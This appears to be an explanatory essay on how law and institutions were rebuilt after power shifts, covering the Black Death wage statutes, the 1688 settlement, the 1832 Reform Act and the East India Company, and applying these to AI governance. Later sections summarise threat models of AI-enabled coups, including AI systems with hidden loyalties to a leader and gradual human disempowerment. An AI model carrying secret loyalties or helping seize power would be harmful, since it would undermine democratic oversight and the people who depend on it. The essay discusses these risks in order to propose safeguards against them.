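# How law and institutions were rebuilt after major shifts in power, and what this history offers the governance of advanced AI

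## What it means for law to be rebuilt after power shifts

Law gives kings, parliaments, courts, regulators and licensed companies the right to command others. People also get their way through money, weapons, numbers or control of something others need, and the law does not always reflect who has these. When a group, a company or a state has quickly gained a great deal of such power, rulers and legislators have sometimes rebuilt the law in response, sometimes amended parts of it, and sometimes left it unchanged. Historians, economists and political scientists have long argued about these episodes. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) governance have begun to draw on them because they expect AI to shift power on a similar scale.

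### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Institutions as the Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2004). The paper distinguishes *de jure* power, which political institutions assign, from *de facto* power, which a group has regardless of the law. A parliament's right to approve taxes is de jure power. Medieval peasants had no such right, but they could sometimes organise a revolt, which gave them de facto power.

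In this account, de facto power has two sources. One is a group's ability to act together even though each member would rather leave the risk to the others. The other is wealth, which pays for soldiers and for influence over existing institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues model only wealth because, they say, nobody has a satisfactory theory of when groups manage to act together. This omission matters for the Black Death, when much depended on whether landlords could stay united.

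A *power shift* is a large change in who holds de facto power, within a country or between countries. For instance, Atlantic trade enriched English merchants in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries until they and the landed gentry could field armies that could defeat the king. *Restructuring* is a change in who may make, enforce or challenge rules. A king restructures the law when he gives up the power to tax without parliament's consent, but not when he cuts a tax, which only adds a rule under the old arrangement. A *critical juncture* is a period in which a shock makes large institutional change possible and small initial differences determine its direction. The Black Death is the standard example.

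Acemoglu and colleagues arrange these pieces in a loop. Political institutions determine who has de jure power, and the distribution of resources determines who has de facto power. Together, these two kinds of power determine current economic institutions and the next period's political institutions. Economic institutions then shape growth and the new distribution of resources, and the loop begins again. The loop mostly reproduces existing arrangements, because officeholders protect the rules that put them in office and the rich press for rules that preserve their wealth. Acemoglu and colleagues say that change tends to need an outside shock, which could come from new technology.

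Why would a newly powerful group want new institutions, when it could simply demand the policies it likes? Their answer is the *commitment problem*: a promise is hard to believe when the person making it will later have both the power and a motive to break it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), published when the three economists won the prize, explains how this blocks reform from both sides. An elite that promises reform can go back on its word. Reformers who promise to compensate the elite for stepping aside have no reason to pay once it has done so. (Acemoglu and Robinson's model of why elites extended the vote starts from this problem.)

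### A sequence for comparing episodes

Five steps give a common frame for episodes that otherwise have little in common:

1. De facto power moves.
2. The old rules stop working, because the people they bind can now escape them or the people they protect no longer can rely on them.
3. An event forces a decision.
4. The parties reach a settlement, which may be a new constitution, a new agency, a treaty or only a tacit understanding.
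5. The settlement lasts or decays.

This is an organising device, not a law of history. Real episodes skip steps, take them in a different order or stall halfway, and a power shift may never lead to a settlement. The Black Death fits only loosely, which is one reason to begin with it.

### The plague and the English wage laws

The plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and England in June 1348. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) estimates that it killed 30 to 50 percent of the population across Europe and the Middle East over five years, and around 55 percent in England. The disease killed people but left land, livestock and buildings intact. Each surviving worker therefore had more land to work, and landlords had fewer workers to choose from.

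About half of the English population were serfs in 1300. A serf owed his lord labour or payments and could not lawfully leave the land, and lords could extract nearly everything he produced beyond subsistence. The plague gave serfs bargaining power, but not immediately. Crops went unharvested, prices rose by 27 percent between 1348 and 1350, and English real wages fell by about 20 percent over the first two years and rose only afterwards.

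The crown moved quickly to stop wages rising. An ordinance of 1349 ordered workers to serve at pre-plague pay, and two years later Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers because the ordinance was not being obeyed. In the statute's text, reproduced in Fordham's *Statute of Laborers, 1351*, the Commons complain that workers were refusing to work for less than double or treble their old wages. The statute returned wages to their level in 1346 or a few years earlier. A mower was to get five pence an acre, a reaper two pence a day in the first week of August and three in the second, and a master carpenter three pence a day. Workers had to carry their tools openly to market towns and take employment in a public place, so that nobody could strike a private bargain. Farm workers had to swear twice a year to obey, and those who refused went into the stocks for three days or more, or to gaol. Craftsmen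 and labourers swore before the justices. Breaking the oath meant forty days in prison for a first offence and a quarter of a year for a second, with the penalty doubling at each further conviction. An employer could sue to recover any excess pay. If nobody sued, officials collected the excess from the worker and set it against the town's tax bill, which gave his neighbours a reason to report him.

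Jedwab and colleagues judge that the statute's limits were highly effective in holding down money wages during the 1350s and weakened only later. The statute is often called a failure from the start, as in an essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Jedwab and colleagues attribute the later weakening to a free-rider problem among landlords. Each lord gained if all the others kept wages low, but his own fields would go to waste unless he paid the going rate. The landlords managed to act as a cartel for some years, but their cooperation broke down over the following decades. Workers also realized that a much better contract was worth paying a low fine.

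Serfdom declined in the same way. The number of English serfs fell from about two million before the plague to around one million in 1400, still 35 percent of the population, and to a few thousand by 1500. In a study of 28 manors reported by Jedwab and colleagues, the historian Mark Bailey found that serfs became free mostly by moving away, and less through formal grants of freedom or organised resistance. The Peasants' Revolt of 1381 was a reaction to high taxes and to lords who were still trying to collect servile dues. But serfdom declined largely because a great many serfs left, although Parliament had passed laws meant to prevent this.

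After 1500, lords in eastern Europe imposed serfdom for the first time or made it stricter, and it lasted until the nineteenth century.

### The dispute over why east and west diverged

Acemoglu and Robinson made this contrast famous in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). They argue that the plague raised the value of labour, which gave lords everywhere a stronger incentive to coerce workers. Only the eastern lords succeeded, because institutions that had differed slightly before the plague left western lords weaker, and the plague turned that small difference into a large one.

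M. M. Postan and other historians had explained the end of serfdom by population alone. In their account, peasants became scarce, and competition for them forced lords to give up rents, labour services and finally control over the peasants' persons. Robert Brenner's 1976 essay *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* argued that population could hardly be the deciding cause, because similar demographic trends across Europe accompanied very different outcomes. Brenner thought the deciding cause was the balance of power between lords and peasants, above all whether lords could use force to take more than custom or the market would give them. He held that such class relations are resilient and do not simply change with supply and demand.

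The demographic historians replied that Brenner had caricatured them. *Population and Class Relations in Feudal Society* (1985), a chapter in the volume that collected the debate, denies that they ever treated population as all-determining or ignored the exploitation of serfs. That may be a fair defence of their books, but the chapter covers only western Europe, mainly England. It therefore doesn't answer Brenner's argument about the contrast with eastern Europe, which is the harder problem for a demographic theory.

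Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, offered a way to keep something of both views. In their model an employer chooses an amount of force, *g*. A worker who refuses the job gets *ū* − *g*, that is, what she could have elsewhere (*ū*) less the harm the employer can do to her before she gets away. Force costs the employer something, and the cost depends partly on the law. Scarce labour then pulls in two directions:

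- It raises the price of what workers produce. Each worker's effort is worth more, and so is forcing her to supply it.
- It raises *ū*, because towns and other employers are short of hands too. Workers with better alternatives put in less effort under coercion, so employers gain less by coercing them.

Labor scarcity increases coercion only if it raises the price of output by more than it raises the value of workers' outside options. In western Europe, serfs could run to a town or another landlord. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker cities, so a lord there could profit from scarcity with less fear that his workers would leave.

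Two later studies support the mechanism. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, examined 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757 and found more coercion where there was more land per worker. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, collected thousands of Estonian serf contracts and found that labor scarcity increased coercion, especially where workers lacked alternatives. Because serfdom was already law in both places, the studies help explain how hard lords pressed their rights, but much less why lords had those rights.

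On that point, Jedwab and colleagues cite Peters (2019), who argues that kings who depended on their nobles for military service had to grant their demands for serfdom. Western kings could refuse because they increasingly paid for standing armies out of taxes and loans. This would make the "small difference" one of public finance, whereas Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to cities. The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on what a society would need to have in place before a shock.

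There are also reasons to doubt that this was one shock with two outcomes. Serfdom hardened in the east about a century and a half after the plague, and by then western demand for Polish and Baltic grain had made forced labour more profitable. The plague may also have been milder in the east. No one has reliable national mortality figures for eastern Europe, but Jedwab and colleagues' map, built from local estimates, suggests that death rates in eastern cities were relatively low. The plague may have started the divergence, but it seems unlikely to have done so alone.

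### Sudden and gradual change

The theory of critical junctures focuses on moments of shock. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen focused more on the periods between shocks, and distinguished four ways institutions change without a rupture.

*Displacement* is the replacement of old rules by new ones, which can happen slowly, as when English landlords and tenants exchanged servile tenancies for copyhold, a less burdensome form of tenure. *Layering* adds new rules on top of old ones. The Statute of Labourers did this when it laid national wage rates and justices over the custom of each manor. In *conversion* people turn an existing rule to a new purpose. *Drift* leaves the wording alone while the world changes, so that the rule comes to have a different effect. A law that ties a serf to his manor means much less when the next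 landlord will hire him and ask no questions. (Acemoglu and Robinson also write of "institutional drift", but they mean the slow accumulation of small differences between similar societies.)

Explaining the decline of English serfdom requires both kinds of theory, because the plague that caused it was as sudden as any cause in European history, but the decline took 150 years. The R Street essay presents the aftermath of the plague as deep structural change within a single human lifetime, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that a third of England's people were still serfs in 1400. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves allow for the slower route. They write that de facto power sometimes overturns political institutions but often only changes how the existing ones work in practice, including whether anyone obeys them.

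### AI as a possible critical juncture

Claims that AI will shift power come in at least four versions. If machines do work that people now do for pay, bargaining power passes from workers to the owners of capital, the reverse of what the plague did. If a few companies control systems that governments depend on, power passes from states to companies. If one or two countries stay well ahead in AI, power passes to them from other countries. And if people hand over decisions that they cannot later take back, power passes from people to AI systems. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and a remedy for one shift may make another worse. For example, a government that took control of its leading AI companies would recover power from them, but might also gain power over other countries.

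Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, apply the idea of a critical juncture directly to AI and focus mostly on differences between states. They give four reasons to expect institutions in different countries to diverge. AI affects many sectors, each in its own way. It develops much faster than law. Access is very unequal, with the United States and China holding over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance while 2.2 billion people are not online. Governments also disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates sees it as a route to industrialisation and appointed an AI minister, whereas Britain, worried about large-scale harm, set up an institute to test models. Nagar and Eaves expect institutions to diverge most if AI capabilities grow fast and stay concentrated, and much less if they grow slowly and spread.

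Their evidence understates the speed of AI progress. They cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, which is a long-run average. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though that figure predates a correction that somewhat lowered the scores of recent models.

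Their example of slow law is also a case of conversion, since a law meant to protect creative work was used against fake images. In a 2024 study, American platforms took down deepfakes when the complaint alleged copyright infringement but left them up when it alleged a violation of privacy, because only copyright had a specific law behind it. Internet law also has cases of drift, in which a statute's wording stays the same while the industry it regulates changes.

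Nagar and Eaves recommend that governments learn what is happening at the frontier of AI, collect data on how people use it, plan for several scenarios and, in poorer countries, close the digital divide. The advice is sensible, but it rests on an account of the plague in which eastern lords capped workers' pay and western lords did not. English lords did cap pay in the statute of 1351, which set rates in pence per acre and imposed prison terms. They understood what the plague had done to the labour market and legislated within a few years, but they had no way to keep the rule in force once workers could leave and other landlords were willing to hire them. Better information would not have solved that problem, and in their four recommendations Nagar and Eaves say little about how an AI regulator could keep its own rules in force.

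## Why ruling groups shared power in 1688 and 1832

English lords could not hold workers to the wage law of 1351 once the workers had somewhere better to go. The seventeenth-century Stuart kings had a similar difficulty with lenders. No court could make a king repay a loan, and people who expected him to default could keep their money. Charles I forced wealthy subjects to lend to him. In 1672 Charles II stopped most payments from the Exchequer, leaving the London bankers who had financed him with more than a million pounds in unpaid claims. Defaulting saved money at once but made the next loan harder to get, so the king himself would have gained from a binding commitment to repay.

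### The settlement of 1688

In November 1688 William of Orange, the Dutch ruler who had married James II's daughter Mary, landed in England with an army. Several of James's senior officers defected to William, and James fled to France. Parliament offered the crown to William and Mary, and in 1689 it passed the Bill of Rights, which forbade the Crown to levy taxes, suspend laws or keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

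*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) argues that these changes solved the Crown's commitment problem, which was that lenders could not trust it to keep its promises. A king who wanted to cheat his lenders now needed the consent of Parliament, where lenders and their friends had seats. He could also no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. And Parliament's side had removed two kings in forty years, so he had reason to believe it would remove a third.

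North and Weingast's evidence is the public debt. The government owed about £1 million in 1688, nearly £17 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from about 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent at the end of the decade, and to 3 percent by the late 1730s. Lenders would normally charge a borrower more as its debts multiplied, so North and Weingast inferred that they had become much more confident of being repaid.

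Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found, however, that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. They moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that protected property less well. The 14 percent rate from which North and Weingast measure the fall also dates from after the settlement, so that fall is weak evidence of what the settlement achieved. The growth of the debt is better evidence, because investors lent sums that no Stuart king had raised. But they seem to have wanted decades of repayment before they would lend at low rates.

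The settlement also left the monarch in control of part of the Crown's money. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, point out that Parliament approved the military budget every year but gave the monarch a lifetime income for civil government, the Civil List, to spend freely. Civil List spending was 27 to 35 percent of current expenditure in the peacetime years 1699 to 1701. Monarchs used it to reward loyal MPs, who were supposed to restrain the Crown, with pensions, contracts and jobs that involved no work. George III spent more than £60,000 on the general election of 1780.

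### A model of why elites extend the vote

The promises of 1689 were made to people with property. By the nineteenth century Parliament was the ruling group, and most of the population had no vote and little reason to trust it. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) argues that the rich elite gave the vote to a poor majority that was going to tax it because the elite feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise of future redistribution.

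In the model, everyone owns some capital, which stands for land, skills and machines. A unit of capital yields *A* in the market, or a smaller amount, *B*, in household production, which is not taxed. This limits how much the state can tax, because at any rate above (*A* − *B*)/*A* everyone takes their capital out of the market and the revenue disappears. The state divides what it collects equally among everyone, so taxes move income from rich to poor.

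Each period runs as follows:

1. Everyone learns whether a revolution is possible at the moment. It is possible with probability *q*, whatever happened in the period before.
2. The elite either extend the vote or keep it to themselves and choose a tax rate.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's capital. The poor take the share that survives and the rich lose everything.
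4. If the elite have extended the vote, the poor majority sets the tax from then on. Nobody can take the vote away again.

Suppose a unit of capital yields 1 in the market and 0.5 at home, so the highest workable tax is 50 percent. Four people in five are poor and own 1 unit of capital each. The rest own 16 each, so the average is 4. After a revolution, 35 percent of the capital survives. People value income in the next period at 0.9 times income now.

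If the elite rule and levy no tax, a poor person gets 1 per period and a rich person gets 16. After a revolution, the poor, who are four-fifths of the population, share 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, or 1.75 each. In a democracy, they set the tax at 50 percent. A poor person then keeps 0.5 of her income and receives 2 from the state, for a total of 2.5, while a rich person's income drops to 10.

The elite would prefer to pay only while the poor are dangerous. At the highest tax a poor person gets 2.5 in a threatening period and falls back to 1 in a quiet one, a loss of 1.5. Any later period is quiet with probability 1 − *q*, and discounting reduces the loss by a tenth. Averaged over the future, the offer is worth

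2.5 − 1.35(1 − *q*)

per period. The poor accept if this comes to at least 1.75, which requires a *q* of about 0.44. Acemoglu and Robinson call this threshold *q*\*.

Suppose a revolution is possible in six periods out of ten. The elite can then keep the peace with a tax of about 39 percent whenever the threat appears, and each rich person loses an average of 3 per period, compared with 6 under democracy. If a revolution is possible in only one period out of five, even the highest tax is worth just 1.42 to the poor. They know that the payments will stop when the danger passes and may not resume for a long time, so only a lasting transfer of power will satisfy them.

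So a more frequent threat makes the elite less likely to extend the vote, because workers who can threaten revolt in most years don't need the vote to keep the payments coming. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without extending the franchise, whereas Britain and France extended it. If the poor could win more from a revolution, however, the elite would have to share power in more cases. For example, if 40 percent of the capital survived a revolution instead of 35, the threshold would rise to 0.63.

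The model also assumes away the difficulty of organising a revolt. In the model, only people who take part share the spoils, so nobody is tempted to leave the fighting to others.

### The correction

*Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) later amended the proposition that contains this result. An example shows that the original version cannot be quite right. Suppose a revolution is possible in one period out of five, and everyone expects the elite to extend the vote as soon as the threat appears. The elite can then do better by delaying once, paying the highest transfer now and keeping the vote to themselves until the next threat. The poor would accept this, because they expect to get the vote next time and prefer waiting to a revolution. But if the elite always delay, the poor have no reason to expect the vote, and they revolt.

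With these numbers, the elite are certain to extend the vote at the first threat only if *q* is below about 0.07. Between 0.07 and 0.44, neither side can follow a fixed rule, and the outcome depends partly on chance. At *q* = 0.2, the elite extend the vote in about a quarter of threatening periods and otherwise offer transfers, which the poor sometimes refuse. The main prediction still holds in a weaker form, since the elite are less likely to extend the vote at any given threat when threats are more frequent. But revolutions can now happen, whereas in the original proposition the elite always prevented them.

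*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* is the published comment on the correction.

The comment (*Journal of Politics*, 2020) examines another assumption, that the elite must hand over either all power or none. Suppose the elite can instead hand over just enough to leave the poor indifferent between accepting and revolting. The poor then gain nothing extra by waiting for the next threat, so the elite can no longer cheat in this way, and the threshold in the example returns to 0.44. If a revolution is possible in one period out of ten, the poor need enough power to secure a tax of about 19 percent in quiet periods. If it is possible in four out of ten, they need only enough to secure a tax of about 4 percent.

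*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) had already developed this version of the model and tested it on Russia. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created the *zemstvo*, an elected local assembly that could levy taxes and spend them on schools and health care. The law set the number of peasant seats in each district, which varied widely. Peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often between 1851 and 1863, as the model predicts and most rival theories do not.

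The same data are evidence against the model's explanation. Under the model, the elite should have responded to frequent unrest with more redistribution where peasants had no zemstvo, or local assembly. Dower and colleagues measured redistribution by the spread of rural schools and found that its relationship with unrest was more negative in districts without a zemstvo. Perhaps officials did not want to give rebellious peasants seats in an assembly.

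### What moved Parliament in 1832

In 1830 at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no MPs of their own, while Dunwich, a medieval port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two. That November Earl Grey formed a government of Whigs, an aristocratic faction that favoured limited reform. Their opponents, the Tories, had blocked reform for decades. The Whigs' bill abolished many of the "rotten boroughs" like Dunwich, gave seats to the industrial cities, and gave the vote in towns to men who occupied property worth £10 a year.

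The bill passed its main vote in the Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Grey called an election, which became something close to a referendum on reform, and won it. The House of Lords rejected a second version in October, and riots followed. In May 1832 Grey resigned because the king would not create enough new lords to outvote the Tories. After more unrest, and after the Duke of Wellington tried and failed to form a government, the king gave in and the Lords let the bill through.

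The 1831 election came just after the Swing riots, in which farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines across southern England. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted how many took place within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. The average was 9.5, and 35 constituencies had none. Whigs and their Radical allies won on average 43 percent of a constituency's seats in 1830, before the riots, and 57 percent in 1831. By the simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of this rise, or some seven percentage points.

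Riots might have been more common in places that were already turning towards reform. To address this, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots began in the village of Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads, so travel time from Sevenoaks predicts how many riots a place would see. This method and a comparison of similar constituencies gave effects two to five times as large. The upper end is hard to believe, since the riots would then account for more than twice the swing that took place. It is much easier to believe that they had some effect, since riots near a constituency do not predict its result in 1830, before most of them had happened.

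*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines how members of Parliament voted when the reform bill survived by a majority of one. Among MPs of the same party, rural riots made no difference to how they voted. Urban violence had some influence, but petitions and peaceful campaigning had more. MPs were also more likely to support the bill if their constituency was in a county that would gain seats. Two more votes against would have defeated the bill, so any one of these influences could have decided the outcome.

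The two studies can be reconciled because voters in a market town had seen the fires in the surrounding fields, while most MPs did not live in the places they represented. Peaceful pressure is also hard to separate from the threat of violence, since an MP learns from a mass meeting both what people want and how many of them can gather in one place.

Grey told the Lords in November 1830 that "the principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution", and Acemoglu and Robinson quote a version of this as evidence for their theory. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows that their version joins statements from two different occasions. He also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change of the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, rather than an uprising. That reading fits the rest of the speech fairly well,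 although Grey also spoke there of avoiding "violent disturbance". His letters suggest that his support for reform was not steady. According to the London Review of Books' *Lord Grey*, he warned his son against taking up reform in February 1830, nine months before he took it up himself. By then there had been a revolution in France, riots at home, and a split among the Tories that gave him his chance at office.

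### Who got the vote

A larger problem for the theory is that the farm labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. Acemoglu and Robinson concede in a footnote that, in their model, an extension of the vote that leaves the poor in a minority "has no commitment value", so by that standard the act made no binding promise to the poor.

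Radicals said so at the time. A writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian* of November 1831, which Osborne reproduces, compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty people a sovereign each. He pays the five strongest and cleverest in full and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The five stand for the middle class and the fifteen for the workers.

Cox and colleagues' account of the act fits this better. In their view, the Whigs wanted to finish the work of 1689. In 1831 they put civil spending under Parliament's control. The Reform Act then reduced the influence of the Crown and the great landowners over elections, partly by taking the vote from poor men who lived outside the boroughs where they voted. The electorate shrank in a third of the surviving boroughs. In 1835 the Whigs gave towns elected councils that controlled their own budgets and had to set up police forces.

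English gentlemen had opposed professional police for more than a century because they feared the king would use them. Once taxpayers' representatives controlled the money, the gentlemen no longer had this reason to object. In 81 boroughs that set up a force in 1836, policing took 23 percent of spending the next year, which implies that total spending rose by about 30 percent. On this account, the riots may have led property owners to support reform to get better protection. The local election results cannot show whether owners wanted protection or wanted to make concessions, because either motive would produce more Whig votes near the riots.

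In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, Lizzeri and Persico accept that a latent threat of violence helped, but doubt that the threat alone was serious enough to persuade the elite. They think part of the elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then have to spend on public goods instead of favours.

The commitment theory is more convincing for 1867 than for 1832. In 1867 a second Reform Act made working-class men the majority in every urban constituency. The Act followed a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and taxes rose from 8 percent of national product that year to almost 19 percent by 1927. For 1832 the evidence points to a bargain between the landed elite and the middle class, which fear of the poor helped bring about.

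### If the elite need people less

In nearly all of these explanations, the elite needed something from outsiders. Labourers could stop burning haystacks, the middle class could pay for police, and a politician could use new voters against his rivals. In 1688 the Crown needed lenders, and James II lost his throne partly because his officers deserted him. Advanced AI could weaken several of these needs at once, because a ruling group whose machines did most of the work would depend less on workers, perhaps less on soldiers, and less on taxes from wages.

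In the example, this would lower the share of capital the poor could keep after a revolution. Rebels who seize a farm can work it, but they may be unable to run a data centre whose owners have locked its systems. Machines that defended the elite and made revolts likely to fail would have much the same effect. The table is based on the assumption that a revolution is possible in three periods out of ten, with everything else as before.

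| Share the poor keep | Value of revolution to a poor person | Threshold *q*\* | What prevents a revolution at *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.44 | Only shared power |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.26 | A 45% tax while the threat lasts |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.07 | A 23% tax while the threat lasts |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | None | No concession needed |

The elite first lose their reason to share power, then their reason to pay. At a share of 0.20, a revolution would leave a poor person with exactly what she already has. There are still as many poor people, with the same needs and work, and the country is no poorer.

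The exact figures mean little, and AI would probably change more than one of them. If AI doubled what each rich person owned, the poor would gain more from a revolution, and the share would have to fall to about 0.11 before the elite could ignore them. Automation would therefore let the elite ignore the poor only if it weakened the poor faster than it enriched the owners.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument that doesn't depend on a revolt or a plot. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or to care what they think. Companies that rely on AI can outcompete those that rely on people, and can use the proceeds to influence the state. People could end up with little influence over the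 economy or government even if everyone involved is responding sensibly to competition.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this to the "resource curse" in countries that depend on oil. Rulers who get their income from oil don't need a productive population and often invest little in one. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies everywhere a similar incentive. They therefore favour AI that makes individuals more productive, and want the benefits and control of AI to be spread widely.

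### Can people keep the power they already have?

One reply is that people in democracies already have the vote. In the example, democracy gives each poor person 2.5 even if a revolution would give her nothing, because the example assumes that nobody can take the vote back. If that assumption holds, losing de facto power does not harm people who already have de jure power.

Extensions of the vote have not always held. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Southern US states later disfranchised most of their Black citizens. If an elite can withdraw the vote as soon as the danger passes, then in the model the vote is worth no more than temporary transfers. The vote can also lose value if elections continue but elected officials control less and less of what matters.

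A government that wants to abolish elections has usually needed many people to help, or at least not to resist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove that need. They are most concerned about leaders deploying AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone building a secret loyalty into systems that others then rely on, and a small group having sole access to AI that is very good at strategy, weapons or hacking. In 1688 James II's officers could change sides, which an army of machines built to obey him would not have done. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful ones.

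These measures need to be in place before anyone is in a position to ignore them. The second reply, that countries can legislate redistribution while workers and voters are still strong, also depends on acting early. The model supports doing so. If people expect this to be their last chance, *q* is close to zero, and even the most generous temporary payment is worth only 1.15 to them, against 1.75 from a revolution. They should insist on lasting institutions instead. But they would have to organise around a forecast, while many of them may still have good jobs, and the institutions would have to survive after their leverage had gone. The settlement of 1689 had an advantage here, because the Crown kept fighting wars and needing new loans.

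Oil states give some grounds for hope because they have turned out so differently. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The Gulf monarchies share much of their oil income with their citizens but give them little say in who rules. In Equatorial Guinea most people have stayed poor. States whose income does not depend on citizens' work can therefore develop in different ways, and the institutions they had before the money arrived seem to matter a great deal. But even the richest oil state still needs people to run its ministries, staff its army and drill its wells, so none of them shows what happens when a government can do without almost everyone.

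Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on income from AI, which would pay for redistribution and subsidise human participation in important sectors. Such a tax would raise money, but it might not preserve citizens' leverage. Taxpayers gained power over the Crown because it needed their consent, and a state that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have a strong reason to listen to them. If the state passed the money on as an annual payment, citizens would depend on a transfer that a later government could stop. Shares with voting rights would be somewhat safer, because an owner has a legal claim and a say in what the company does, though a government could also change the law that protects those rights.

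How much a tax can raise also depends on how easily owners can avoid it, which *B* measures in the model. AI systems may be easier to move abroad than farms or factories. If *B* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the highest workable tax would fall from 50 to 20 percent, and democracy would give each poor person 1.6 instead of 2.5. People could keep the vote and still lose most of what it gets them, unless governments agreed to tax AI income wherever its owners moved it.

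## How Parliament took back power from the East India Company

The English East India Company used its power on the other side of the world, whereas the settlements of 1689 and 1832 divided power among people who lived under one government. Much of the Company's power began as *delegated power*, which is public power, such as taxing or policing, that a state has handed to a private body. Parliament started to take this power back in 1773 and finished only in 1858.

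### Powers by charter

Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 and gave it a fifteen-year monopoly of English trade with Asia. It could also make rules for its employees and fine or imprison those who broke them. Ilbert's *Government of India*, a legal history, lists what later monarchs added. From 1661 the company could build forts, judge the people who lived under its authority and make war on non-Christians. In 1669 Charles II let it have Bombay for £10 a year. By 1686 it could also mint coins, raise an army and appoint admirals.

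The Crown kept some ways of taking these powers back. James I's charter of 1609 had no end date, but the Crown could cancel it on three years' notice if it proved harmful to the nation. The charter of 1683, which let the company raise troops, reserved the Crown's right to make war and peace. But London could supervise very little, because a letter took about five months to reach India and the reply took another five.

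After 1688 Parliament decided who got the monopoly, and it used this power to raise money. In 1698 the company offered the state a loan of £700,000 in return for a legal monopoly, but, as Ilbert explains, the Chancellor of the Exchequer wanted more than it could lend. A rival group lent £2 million and received the trading rights, and the two companies merged about ten years later. The exclusive rights ran for limited terms, so the company had to keep asking Parliament to extend them.

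### The taxes of Bengal

In 1757 company troops under Robert Clive defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, the nawab's nominal overlord, granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. This gave a trading company with shareholders in London the tax revenue of a territory with at least twice England's population.

The British state had arguably delegated nothing, because an Indian ruler had made the grant. *The Government of India Act*, a commentary on a later law, traces British authority in India both to the Crown and Parliament and to the Mughals and other Indian rulers. The company's directors had long used one source of authority against the other, telling their agents to take Mughal grants in the company's name rather than the English nation's.

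Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, traced how the East India Company's directors described their authority in the records of 16,740 company meetings between 1678 and 1795. When they petitioned Parliament in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". By the 1770s they spoke only of rights and had come to treat the government of Bengal as the company's own possession, regardless of what the Crown had granted.

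In 1767 the East India Company claimed that the public had no right to a share of Bengal's taxes. Lord Chatham, the prime minister, thought that Bengal belonged to the Crown. Parliament opened an inquiry, but the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and nobody settled the question of ownership. The company kept control of Bengal's taxes, courts and army, and the Treasury now had a financial interest in the company continuing to collect the taxes.

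### A loan with conditions

Famine struck Bengal in 1769–70. William Dalrymple, a historian of the East India Company, says the company raised tax rates during the famine, according to NDTV's *ईस्ट इंडिया कंपनी जैसा साम्राज्य खड़ा कर रहे हैं AI दिग्गज*, a Hindi report on an essay he published in August 2026. *British India*, an online history, estimates that a sixth of the population died. It also reports that the company's tax revenue fell by £400,000 while its military costs rose by more than £160,000. Trade in Europe was depressed, so the company could not sell its goods quickly enough to cover the gap.

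In 1772 the company asked the government for help. Lord North, the prime minister, would lend it £1.5 million only if Parliament could regulate it. Earlier loans had come without oversight, and the directors replied that they would rather do without the money. They objected most to losing control of appointments. An exchange of letters with India took ten months, so the men they sent there could start and end a war before London heard that it had begun.

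The Commons resolved that the company's territory and its civil and military powers belonged to the state, but North chose not to press the claim. Srivastava recounts that North also left the company's monopoly in place because it was the main channel through which money from Bengal reached Britain.

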